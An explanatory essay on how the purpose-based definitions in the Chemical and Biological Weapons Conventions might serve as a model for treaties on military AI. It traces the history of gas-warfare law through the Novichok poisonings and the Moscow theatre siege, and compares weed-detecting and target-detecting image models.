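# Drafting AI agreements that cover military uses without enumerating them

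## What is a general-purpose criterion, and what problem would it solve for AI?

A general-purpose criterion is a treaty rule that covers every item in a broad class unless its holder intends it for a purpose the treaty permits. The best-known example is in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. States signed the CWC in January 1993, and it entered into force in 1997. It has 193 members, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements. Its negotiators copied the criterion from the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents and toxins as weapons. Neither treaty depends on a complete list of forbidden substances, so a newly invented poison would count as a chemical weapon under the CWC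 if somebody made it to gas people.

Anyone drafting an agreement on military AI faces a similar difficulty. The software changes every few months, much of it has ordinary civilian uses, and a text that named particular systems would be out of date before enough states had ratified it. A rule about purposes might last longer. It is less clear whether such a rule could work for software, and the chemical case helps show why.

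### A gas and an image detector

Germany first used phosgene, a toxic gas, as a weapon on 19 December 1915, injuring more than 1,000 British soldiers and killing more than 100, according to the medical review *Mechanism of Phosgene-Induced Acute Lung Injury and Treatment Strategy*. According to the same review, phosgene made up a quarter of all chemical warfare agents produced and accounted for 85% of the deaths from them.

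Phosgene is also an industrial raw material. CDC's *Phosgene*, a fact sheet from the US public health agency, gives its military name, CG, and its main civilian uses, in making plastics and pesticides. Manufacturers also turn it into ingredients for paints, coatings and insulating foam. Li and Pauluhn (2017), in *Phosgene-induced acute lung injury (ALI)*, put world production at about 15 million tonnes a year; another review, *Phosgene-Induced acute lung injury*, puts it nearer 12 million and rising. Plants commonly make the gas on demand from carbon monoxide and chlorine. A factory making phosgene for foam and one making it for shells could use the same reaction, and a chemist could not tell their samples apart.

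Technology with both civilian and military uses is usually called dual-use. The term causes confusion because some writers use it for anything that can do both good and harm, as *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) points out in a footnote. The two senses overlap but are not the same. A chatbot that helps a lone terrorist brew a toxin is dual-use in the second sense, though no army is involved. Software that schedules lorry repairs for a haulage firm and an infantry brigade is dual-use in the first sense and fairly harmless in either place. The civilian-and-military sense is the useful one for deciding what a military may do.

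Image recognition is a close AI counterpart to phosgene. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of object detectors that dates from 2016. A YOLO model draws labeled boxes around the objects in a picture in a single pass through one neural network, which makes it fast enough to run on a moving machine. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture*, Zdraveska, Spasev and colleagues (2026) further trained three sizes of a recent version, YOLO26, on seven public collections of weed photographs from places including maize fields, cotton fields and gardens. The aim is a sprayer or weeding robot that treats only the weeds.

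In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested the same family of models on military vehicles. The team came from European arms companies and research institutes, including Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and the Dutch institute TNO. They used six YOLO versions and two variants of a rival design, DETR, as the developers had released them. Most of these models were trained on a collection of everyday photos whose labels include apples, clocks and suitcases as well as cars and people. The researchers merged the relevant labels into two, "person" and "vehicle", and ran the models on 3,316 frames of footage containing battle tanks, armoured carriers and self-propelled howitzers, along with people and civilian cars.

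Even the best model, one of the DETR variants, only approached 30% on the standard accuracy score, and Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military images is still crucial. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) did this kind of training in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, where they trained a small YOLOv11 model to find military objects in pictures taken from drones. Ukraine's forces already use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*.

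The weed study and the target studies used different YOLO releases, so they share a design but not an identical file. The released model also needed further work before it suited either use. When Zdraveska and colleagues tested one of their weed detectors on image collections other than the one it had trained on, its average accuracy score fell from 0.603 to 0.148 on a scale of 0 to 1. Users give the general detector a purpose by choosing the pictures for further training and then connecting the result to a spray nozzle or a munition. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controls over weaponised AI, concludes that legally neither its architecture nor the computing power spent on training makes a model a weapon, but that people can turn it into one through how they develop, modify or deploy it.

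### Lists and purposes

The simplest way to ban something is to name it on a list. A factory manager or a customs officer can then look it up. A laboratory test can show whether a drum contains phosgene, but not what the drum's owner intends to do with it.

But lists go out of date. In a submission to a parliamentary inquiry, *Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson, University of Sussex*, the British scholar of chemical and biological warfare gave two reasons why the CWC's negotiators defined chemical weapons by purpose rather than by substance. Many chemicals are equally useful in peace and war, so a treaty could ban only certain applications of them. Scientific advances could also overtake any list, leaving the treaty limited to the technology that existed when it was written. Walker (2022), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, makes the same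 point. Walker, who worked on arms control at the British Foreign Office for 35 years, credits the criterion with making the treaty "future proof".

A list can also miss old substances. Chlorine was used as a weapon in the First World War, but the CWC's negotiators did not expect anyone to choose it again, according to *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench. They left it off the treaty's lists for that reason and because industry handles more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, far too much to inspect. Inspectors later investigated its suspected use in an attack on the Syrian town of Douma. The CWC forbids using chlorine as a weapon even though it is unlisted, but if the treaty had consisted only of lists, a government could have argued that chlorine was outside the inspectors' authority.

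A list of restricted AI systems would become outdated more quickly. If diplomats had drawn up a list of restricted detectors in 2020, when YOLOv5 was new, it would include none of the six later YOLO releases used across the weed study and the European target study. A developer could also escape such a list with little effort, because developers already make small design changes and give the results new names.

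A numerical threshold, such as a limit on the computing power used in training, avoids the problem of names but still describes the object rather than its use. *The LLM Mirage* warns that such thresholds could miss AI that really is a weapon while burdening harmless AI. Zdraveska and colleagues, for example, trained all of their small detectors on one workstation with a single consumer graphics card. A threshold low enough to cover a targeting model of that size would also cover the weed detector and many student projects.

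A purpose rule is hard to apply because somebody has to judge what a thing is for. Perry Robinson, who called the general-purpose criterion "absolutely vital" to the CWC's future, also warned that it was "not at all easy or costless to implement". He said the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), looked only at the 29 chemicals and 14 families of chemicals on the treaty's lists. Responsibility for all other chemicals fell mainly to national governments, and he thought none matched Britain's efforts, so even a well-written rule can go largely unenforced. Governments may also prefer the lists when it suits them. According to The Trench, Russia tends to stress the lists over the criterion, including on chlorine.

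The CWC uses both a general-purpose criterion and lists of chemicals. The criterion defines what the treaty bans, while the lists, called schedules, identify the chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. Phosgene is the first entry in Schedule 3 of the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, but companies lawfully make millions of tonnes of it. Anyone who releases chlorine to kill has used a chemical weapon, even though chlorine is on no schedule.

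### How the criterion is put together

A general-purpose criterion prohibits everything in a broad class by default, with exceptions for permitted purposes. In the CWC, the class is toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them. These all count as weapons unless they are for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against attack. As the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, the treaty defines the purposes it does not prohibit but does not define a "chemical weapons purpose".

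A rule that listed forbidden purposes would have the same weakness as one that listed forbidden substances, since somebody would eventually think of a new one. A rule that bans every purpose except those it permits covers a new hostile use without any amendment. Its strength then depends on how the permitted purposes are worded, because a vague or broad one can let a good deal through.

The last part is the type-and-quantity test, which requires that the kind and amount of what somebody holds fit the claimed purpose. An OPCW fact sheet of July 2000, also titled *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, calls this consistency a basic component of the criterion. It keeps the rule from resting on the holder's word alone. A foam maker with as much phosgene as its reactors consume passes. If the same company had several years' supply in cylinders and no reactors, it would fail, even if its directors said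 the phosgene was for foam. The test is harder to apply to AI. Anyone can copy a trained model at almost no cost, so quantity means little, though type may still matter if the model has learned to recognise howitzers.

The general-purpose criterion is a test based on the purposes of whoever holds an item. It is unrelated to "general-purpose AI", where the phrase describes a model that can do many different tasks, such as a large language model. A weed detector does only one narrow task, but a general-purpose criterion could still cover it from the day somebody adapted it to find soldiers.

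### Two different gaps

People who complain that AI rules leave out the military may mean one of two things. They may be objecting to an exclusion clause, which exempts military systems from a law that would otherwise apply to them. The European Union's AI Act has one, which Besliu (2026) describes as sweeping in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. Or they may mean that there is no specific agreement on what armed forces may do with AI.

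The law of armed conflict applies to a military's AI as it does to its artillery, and *The LLM Mirage* cites the duty of states to review whether international law would prohibit a new weapon before they use it. But there is no binding agreement written for AI. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that in November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

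Even a successful agreement on autonomous weapons would cover only some military uses of AI. A treaty on weapons that act without human control could leave out a program that ranks intelligence reports, or one that recommends targets to an officer who then decides. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) observed that states may be missing a chance to align the talks on autonomous weapons with the broader discussion of military AI.

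The two gaps need different remedies. If the EU deleted the AI Act's military exclusion, military AI would come under a law written mainly for civilian products, with duties such as risk management and data governance. Those duties might help, but they would not settle when an army may let software choose a target. A new treaty on military AI could settle that without removing the exclusion.

A general-purpose criterion decides what a rule covers, but it does not by itself repeal an exclusion. Suppose a law covered all AI systems except those for permitted purposes, but also contained a clause excluding the armed forces. A court would apply that clause first, and a military targeting system would fall outside the law whatever its purpose. An exclusion can also depend on purpose, by exempting systems built for military ends. The CWC uses purpose the opposite way, to bring chemicals under the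 treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has no general exclusion for armies. It permits military uses that do not depend on poisoning people, so an army may keep a toxic rocket fuel under the same definition that binds a paint company. An equivalent for AI would need a class as clear as "toxic chemicals", a set of permitted purposes that armed forces could accept, and a way to check claims about what a piece of software is for. It is unclear whether anyone can draft a criterion that covers a targeting system but not a weed detector, and whether it would cover the military AI that present laws leave out.

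## How do the chemical and biological weapons treaties cover weapons they do not name?

Governments first tried to ban poison gas by its purpose in 1899, almost a century before the CWC. The wording was so narrow that an army could argue the ban did not apply to it, and later drafters needed several attempts to reach the present rule. Anyone drafting a rule for AI could easily repeat these mistakes.

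### "Sole object"

In the Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, states promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". This was already a kind of purpose test, because it depended on what a shell was for. But the word "projectiles" limited the ban to one means of delivery, and "sole object" allowed any shell that also did something else, such as scattering metal. The declaration also applied only in wars between its parties, and stopped applying once a non-party joined the fighting.

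French troops fired rifle grenades filled with tear gas from August 1914. Germany shelled the British with chemical irritants at Neuve-Chapelle that October and the Russians at Bolimów in January 1915, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas warfare*. These attacks achieved little. The German shells at Neuve-Chapelle held both shrapnel balls and irritant, so spreading gas was not their sole object.

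On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along six kilometres of front and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied trenches. The troops opposite fled, leaving a gap about seven kilometres wide. The Allied governments accused Germany of breaking its promise at The Hague, and Germany replied that the promise covered only shells.

The German reply had some force as a reading of the words, because a cylinder standing in a trench is not a projectile. It was weaker against the Hague Regulations of 1907, which separately forbade "poison or poisoned weapons". A better definition would have removed an excuse, but it might not have prevented the attack. Vec (2017), in *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism*, describes how the German military grew more radical during the war, to the point of evading and denying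 international law, and drew on an older idea that military necessity could cancel the law in an emergency.

A modern equivalent would be a ban on software whose sole function is to choose human targets. A supplier could add route planning to the software and argue that the ban no longer applied.

### Why the ban on use came first

After the war, the victors wrote a wider description into the Treaty of Versailles. Its gas clause, reproduced in Bunn's *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare*, forbade Germany to make or import poisonous gases and "analogous liquids, materials or devices". This wording covered mustard agent, which is a liquid, and applied whether the poison was delivered by shell or cylinder, but it bound only Germany.

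Experts at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 doubted that a general ban on gas weapons was possible. They concluded that nobody could restrict the manufacture of any particular gas, because several war gases had large and growing peacetime uses. Some delegates thought laws might limit the quantities made, but most considered even this impracticable, according to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The American delegation overrode its own experts and obtained a treaty article against the use of gas in war. The treaty never took effect, because France objected to its submarine rules and refused to ratify it.

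The problem came up again in May 1925 at a League of Nations conference in Geneva on the arms trade. The American delegate, Senator Theodore Burton, proposed a ban on exporting gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". France's Colonel Réquin asked whether anyone could distinguish chemicals with no use in war from those with uses in both war and peace. A technical committee put the question to scientists, who answered that peacetime industries used all the materials of chemical warfare every day, according to Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015). Professor Zanetti of Columbia University added that a chemical factory could switch to war production "almost overnight".

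Delegates also complained that a trade ban would be unfair because, as Burton himself acknowledged, countries without a chemical industry would lose their supply while the industrial powers kept making their own gas. The biggest problem was that no general rule yet forbade gas warfare. A government that meant to fight with gas was arguably planning something lawful, so an export rule that depended on warlike intent had little legal basis. The conference dropped the trade ban and prohibited the use of gas instead.

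Hungary had asked for an exception for gas masks and other means of defence, which would have been an early permitted purpose. It withdrew the request after critics objected that regulating defence might imply that gas warfare could continue. Every later version of the criterion has had to address protection in some way.

The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 prohibits the use in war of poisonous gases and analogous materials, and of bacteriological methods of warfare. States remained free to develop, produce and stockpile these weapons, as Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The parties also bound themselves only toward one another, and many added reservations that kept a right to retaliate in kind. A government could therefore stockpile gas and truthfully describe it as a precaution. The breadth of the class also led to disagreement over what it covered. In the 1960s, the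 United States argued that the Protocol did not apply to nontoxic gases and herbicides, while Hungary insisted that it did, according to NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

Zanders argued in an earlier presentation, *A Century of Chemical Weapons* (2015), that a general-purpose criterion works only once states have banned the use of the weapon. The events of 1925 support this view. This is a problem for AI agreements because states have no general ban on using AI in war, and armed forces would hardly accept one. Drafters would first have to decide which conduct to forbid, since otherwise nobody could judge whether a system was meant for it.

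### From the interwar drafts to a German pledge

By the late 1920s, diplomats had accepted that they could not prevent chemical warfare without stopping peacetime preparations for it. In May 1932, a committee of fourteen states at the League's disarmament conference spent two weeks on the question. Its members chose to define chemical weapons by their effect on living bodies, rather than by their composition or how deadly they were. They wanted to cover every toxic chemical, present or future, including tear gas. States would then exempt a small number of legitimate purposes. The committee would have allowed work on protection, but not a stockpile kept for deterrence. Zanders finds the foundations of the general-purpose criterion in the committee's report.

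A British draft convention of March 1933 turned some of this into treaty language. Under Article 52, states could not make, trade or possess substances "exclusively suited" to chemical warfare, except in the quantities needed for protective experiments, medical research and laboratory work. They would have had to report the quantities for protective experiments to an international commission. The article forbade substances suitable for both peace and war only if the holder had "intent to use them" in breach of the ban.

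The British draft referred to intent, quantity and permitted purposes, but it treated dual-use chemicals in almost the opposite way from the CWC. Under the draft, a tank of phosgene was lawful until somebody showed that its owner planned to gas people, whereas under the CWC the same tank is a chemical weapon unless it is for a permitted purpose. The difference matters in a dispute because an accuser rarely has access to the owner's plans. The disarmament conference broke up in 1934 without a treaty, so the draft never gained legal force.

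Twenty years later, a form of the criterion became binding on one country, West Germany. In October 1954, as part of the agreements that let it rearm and join the Western alliance, West Germany undertook not to manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. An annex to the protocol on the control of armaments defined a chemical weapon as equipment designed to use, for military purposes, the toxic, irritant or similar properties of any chemical. The definition also covered the chemicals themselves, but excluded equipment and quantities that did not exceed "peaceful civilian requirements". The biological definition followed the same pattern.

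This is an early general-purpose criterion, with a broad class and an exception that depends on amount. Unlike the later treaties, it measured the amount against civilian need alone and did not expressly allow for military protection. It also restricted manufacture by a single state under close supervision from its allies, so it provides little evidence of whether rivals would accept the same rule for one another.

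### Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC was the first worldwide treaty to apply the criterion to an entire category of weapons. The UN General Assembly approved the text on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none, according to an introduction to the treaty by the legal scholar Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov. Under Article I, a state must never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire two kinds of thing.

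The first is any microbial or other biological agent, or any toxin, "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The article does not list diseases, so it also covers newly designed viruses. It covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", including both those taken from plants and those a chemist makes from scratch.

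The article also forbids weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", so a state that builds a spray tank to spread anthrax violates the treaty even if the tank is empty.

The clause on agents requires that a peaceful purpose justify their type and quantity. It does not use the word "intended", and the test looks more objective than one about a state of mind. A vaccine laboratory can justify small cultures of a dangerous bacterium but would struggle to justify several tonnes, whatever its director intended. The clause's weak point is the word "protective", which later led to disputes over biodefence.

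Even where the BWC's purpose test is clear, the treaty provides almost no machinery for establishing the facts needed to apply it. States can consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council, but they have no inspectorate. In 1997, Cuba alleged that the United States had deliberately spread thrips, a crop-eating insect, over its fields. States held formal consultations under a British chairman but could not reach a definite answer, as Perry Robinson noted in his memorandum to the British parliament. Cuba nevertheless declared itself satisfied.

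### The chemical definition, clause by clause

The CWC keeps the criterion and adds more exact definitions. Its Article I also drops the conditions that weakened the earlier agreements. Members undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to prepare militarily to use them. The U.S. government's official commentary on the CWC, the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, explains that this wording rules out retaliation in kind. The wording also extends the ban to civil wars and purely domestic conflicts, which the Geneva Protocol did not cover.

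Article II(1) of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon in three parts, which apply "together or separately". Part (a) contains the general-purpose criterion, and its phrases have different functions.

The substances covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of chemical weapons are "toxic chemicals and their precursors". Precursors are ingredients that react at any stage to make a toxic chemical, so a state cannot avoid the ban by storing two harmless-looking liquids that become a nerve agent when mixed.

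The Convention then makes an exception for chemicals "intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Intent therefore exempts a chemical from the ban, whereas in the 1933 draft it brought a dual-use chemical under the ban.

The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Under this type-and-quantity test, a chemical must be intended for a permitted purpose and also be of a type and amount that fits it. A small amount intended for poisoning someone is therefore still prohibited, as is a stock far larger than a permitted purpose could require. In the U.S. commentary's example, law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but nerve gas is the wrong type of chemical for recapturing escaped prisoners.

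Parts (b) and (c) of the definition cover munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with them. The drafters worded these parts much more cautiously than part (a). According to the U.S. commentary, "directly" means "solely", so the definition excludes ordinary artillery and aircraft, even though they could deliver gas, and dual-use shells that can spread smoke. This is rather like the "sole object" wording of 1899, but it weakens the CWC less because part (a) covers the poison separately. The chlorine used at Ypres would count as a chemical weapon today, regardless of whether its cylinders did.

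An AI agreement could use the same split, with a broad purpose test for targeting software and a narrow design test for the drones or computers that run it. That way, it would not class every army computer as a weapon.

Article II(2) defines a toxic chemical by its effect. A chemical is toxic if its "chemical action on life processes" can kill people or animals, temporarily disable them or permanently injure them. The definition sets no minimum level of toxicity and applies regardless of the chemical's origin or how it is produced. Many medicines and cleaning products therefore meet it, and the rule would be unreasonably broad without the exception for permitted purposes. The definition does not cover harm to plants, but the OPCW notes that a herbicide could still count if someone deliberately used it to harm people or animals.

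Article II(9) lists the purposes that the treaty does not prohibit:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not depend on toxic properties as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

Of the purposes the Chemical Weapons Convention permits, the military one is the most instructive for AI. It covers fuels, lubricants and cleaning fluids because the test is whether a use depends on the chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare. Software has no such obvious dividing line, since traffic cameras and missiles both rely on the ability to recognise vehicles. The last permitted purpose, law enforcement, has caused a long dispute about which chemicals police may spray or inject.

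Article II(8) applies similar thinking to factories. A chemical weapons production facility can be a plant that makes a chemical on the treaty's strictest list, or one that makes any other chemical with weapons potential and no permitted use above one tonne a year. A government could not run a large plant for a secret new agent and argue that the plant was legal because the agent was not on the lists.

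### What the schedules are for

A bracketed note at the end of Article II(2) of the Chemical Weapons Convention states that the schedules identify toxic chemicals "for the application of verification measures", and a parallel note covers precursors. The U.S. commentary confirmed that the schedules do not define the ban, but predicted that most governments would rely mainly on them to decide what counted as a weapon.

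Schedule 1, the strictest, covers agents such as sarin, VX and mustard, which have few or no uses outside weapons and research. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, including phosgene. Under Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, a state may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined for permitted purposes, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. Smaller limits apply depending on where the work happens.

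| Place of production | Purpose | Limit per year | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per state | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | Within the state's one-tonne total | Yes |
| One other approved facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical, but not protective | Under 100 g each | No |

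A state can stay under these ceilings and still break the treaty. Suppose a government holds 600 kilograms of sarin, well under a tonne, and declares all of it for testing gas masks. Sarin fits that purpose, because engineers may need to know how a filter performs against the real agent. But if the laboratory uses 50 grams in each test and runs 40 tests a year, it needs only two kilograms a year. The 600 kilograms would last 300 years, so the quantity is too large for the declared purpose.

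No sensible programme for testing masks needs that much sarin, and most of it would degrade before the testers could use it. The amount does not fit the claimed purpose, so whatever exceeds a reasonable working supply is a chemical weapon under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, even if every statement about the mask tests is true. An inspector could reach this conclusion from the inventory and the laboratory's records, without finding any document about an attack.

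The example also shows that the test depends heavily on knowing a normal rate of use. For a trained AI model, inspectors would need another measure, perhaps the data used to train it or the equipment connected to it.

The 100-gram rule spares a medical laboratory the paperwork, but it does not exempt small amounts from the ban. Even a few milligrams of VX are a chemical weapon if someone has them to commit murder.

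### Applying the test at home

Article VI(2) of the CWC makes national governments responsible for unlisted chemicals. Each member must "adopt the necessary measures" to ensure that people on its territory, or anywhere else under its control, develop, keep, transfer and use toxic chemicals only for purposes the treaty does not prohibit. Perry Robinson concluded from this wording that, strictly speaking, the CWC prohibits certain purposes for which people may use chemicals, not chemical weapons as such.

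Article VII also requires members to pass criminal laws. Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argued that these laws had to cover any toxic chemical, since a law limited to the schedules would be narrower than the treaty. Almost six years after the CWC took effect, only 42 members, or 28%, had legislation covering all the key areas. Of 86 governments that answered an OPCW questionnaire, 11 had no law to enforce any of the treaty's basic prohibitions. More states have legislated since, but the early record is discouraging for a rule that depends so heavily on national enforcement.

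Perry Robinson considered Britain the best performer, but he noticed that even the British authority's annual report for 1998 did not expressly mention the criterion. He suspected that governments might take the duty too lightly because the danger did not seem immediate.

Section 37 of Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies the act to people in public service, including defence scientists and members of the armed forces, as it does to everyone else. The clause followed a public consultation in 1995, when campaigners, including Sims, pressed for a provision to stop officials from using government service as an excuse. Australia and Canada had already bound the state in their own acts. These governments accepted a purpose rule over their own militaries in domestic criminal law, and the permitted purposes allowed them to do so without giving up fuels or gas masks.

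### Novichok

The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists began developing in the 1970s, have been the hardest test of the criterion so far. The CWC's original schedules named sarin, VX and their close relatives, but did not cover any of the Novichoks. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov helped to reveal the Novichok programme in the press in 1992, a few months before states signed the treaty, and published chemical structures in a memoir in 2008. As late as 2013, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board reported that it had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed.

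On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Somebody had put a Novichok agent on the handle of his front door. The following month, the OPCW's laboratories confirmed that Britain had identified the chemical correctly. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

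The 1899 declaration would not have covered this attack, since nobody fired a projectile, and the Geneva Protocol applies only in war. The CWC did cover it, even though the agent was not listed in its schedules. The agent disrupts the nervous system and can kill, so it is a toxic chemical under Article II(2). Whoever put it on the door handle wanted to poison a man, which is not one of the purposes Article II(9) permits, so it was a chemical weapon under Article II(1)(a). The prohibition holds "under any circumstances", including in peacetime.

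Leaving Novichok agents off Schedule 1 did affect oversight. A state that makes a Schedule 1 agent must declare the facility, report production each year and admit inspectors. It may transfer the agent only to another member, for a permitted purpose and after giving notice. None of these rules applied to Novichok agents while they were unlisted. In May 2018, the Czech president Miloš Zeman said that a military institute in Brno had made, tested and destroyed a small quantity of one, A-230, the year before. Such work can be lawful if its purpose is protection against chemical weapons, and the institute had no duty at the time to declare it as Schedule 1 production.

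The treaty has only a coarse backstop for unlisted chemicals. Chemical plants must declare themselves if they make more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals a year, or 30 tonnes of a compound containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Novichok agents contain phosphorus and fluorine, but a covert programme could produce enough for many assassinations, or even a battlefield stock, while staying well below 30 tonnes.

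The gap may have made little difference, though. A state that held Novichok as a weapon when it joined the CWC had to declare it within 30 days, whether or not the schedules listed it, because the duty to declare chemical weapons follows the general definition. Other members could also have demanded a special inspection if they suspected a violation. Russia never declared any Novichok stock. If it had one, it was already hiding a banned weapon, and a government willing to do that might also have left the agent off a Schedule 1 declaration.

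Listing a chemical mainly makes violations easier to prove. If inspectors find an undeclared facility making a Schedule 1 agent, the missing declaration is itself a breach, whereas with an unlisted agent they must first argue about what it was for. Routine inspections also give honest laboratories a record that others can check, which makes the remaining secret work stand out. But governments have a reason to hesitate before listing an agent, because a public annex shows everyone which chemical structures are worth looking up.

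In November 2019, the members agreed to add two families of Novichok agents and one other compound to Schedule 1, along with a group of nerve agents called carbamates. This was the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect, and the new entries applied from 7 June 2020, more than two years after the Salisbury attack. A military institute that wants a listed Novichok agent for protective research must now make it at a declared facility, because the 100-gram exemption does not cover protective work.

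Within weeks, a poisoning showed that the longer list was incomplete. On 20 August 2020, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia, and doctors in Berlin later treated him for nerve-agent poisoning. In October, the OPCW reported that the substance in his blood and urine was structurally similar to the newly listed Novichok agents but was not on any schedule. *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19* nevertheless lists his poisoning and the attack on the Skripals among recent cases of chemical weapon use.

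## When did permitted purposes become loopholes?

An exception causes more trouble when a government can admit much of what it did and cite treaty wording that seems to allow it. Governments have made such arguments about police work, defence against germ weapons and even civil engineering with nuclear explosives. The poisoning of Alexei Navalny was a different kind of case, because Russia denied any part in it and nobody claimed that it served a purpose the CWC permits.

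### The Moscow theatre siege

On 23 October 2002, about 40 armed Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in Moscow's Dubrovka theatre and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. Three days later, Russian special forces fed an anaesthetic aerosol into the building, waited for it to work and stormed in. The chemicals killed 125 people, according to *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* (Quinn, 2022), which describes the siege as the only large-scale use of such an aerosol up to then. Russia's health minister said the substance was derived from fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller, but the government did not publish its formula.

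Article II(9)(d) of the CWC permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Russia could make a respectable argument that this covered its use of fentanyl to end a hostage-taking. Ending a hostage-taking is police work, fentanyl was not on any of the convention's schedules, and the troops wanted to put people to sleep. The word "including" also suggests that law enforcement is broader than riot control, so police may use some chemicals besides tear gas.

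The case against Russia depends on the type-and-quantity test. The treaty defines a riot-control agent as an unlisted chemical whose irritating or disabling effects "disappear within a short time" after exposure ends. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board concluded in 2018 that drugs acting on the central nervous system do not meet this definition. It warned that these drugs can have a very low safety margin when used as aerosols, because the aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently and the user needs a rapid effect.

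By one argument, an opioid aerosol is the wrong type of chemical for rescuing hostages, whatever the rescuers intend. An anaesthetist measures a dose for one patient and watches the patient breathe, but when the aerosol is released into a theatre full of hostages, each person's dose depends on how close they sit to a vent. A concentration strong enough to disable a militant before he can set off a bomb may also stop a child's breathing.

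Survivors and relatives took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011), the court accepted that using the gas was not in itself a disproportionate response to the threat, but found that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue and medical care badly. The court was applying human rights law, so its judgment did not settle whether the gas was a chemical weapon.

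The law-enforcement exception also lacks the controls that the CWC places on nerve agents. The treaty sets no ceiling on the amount of an unlisted chemical that police can hold. Members must declare the name, structure and registry number of each chemical they hold for riot control, but not the quantity. They do not have to declare drugs that police hold for other kinds of law enforcement, so a government could keep a large stock of fentanyl aerosol without telling the OPCW.

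### The 2021 decision on aerosols

The members took 19 years to respond. On 1 December 2021, their annual conference adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). Its main sentence states that the aerosolised use of these chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision does not amend the treaty and relies on its existing type-and-quantity test. It also notes that munitions specifically designed to cause harm by releasing such aerosols are chemical weapons.

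Australia, Switzerland and the United States initiated the proposal, and the OPCW (2021) listed 52 co-sponsors. A later U.S. government report described the effort as partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes. Under a broad police exception, a state could easily have claimed that such work was for law enforcement.

Eighty-five states voted in favour, 10, including Russia and China, voted against, and 33 abstained. Quinn explains in *OPCW*, a summary of the conference, that a decision of substance needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. Abstentions do not count as votes, so the proposal passed easily. If they had counted, it would have fallen one vote short. Several abstaining states objected to deciding such questions without consensus. Under the CCW's consensus rule, any of the 10 opponents could have blocked the decision.

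Supporters disagree about what they adopted. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) announced that the decision forbids such use in national law enforcement. South Korea, another co-sponsor, told the conference that it "does not create any obligations for States Parties" and only identifies a common understanding. Under general treaty law, a later agreement among the parties about what a text means counts when interpreting it, but ten parties voted against this decision, so it is hard to call it an agreement of all the parties.

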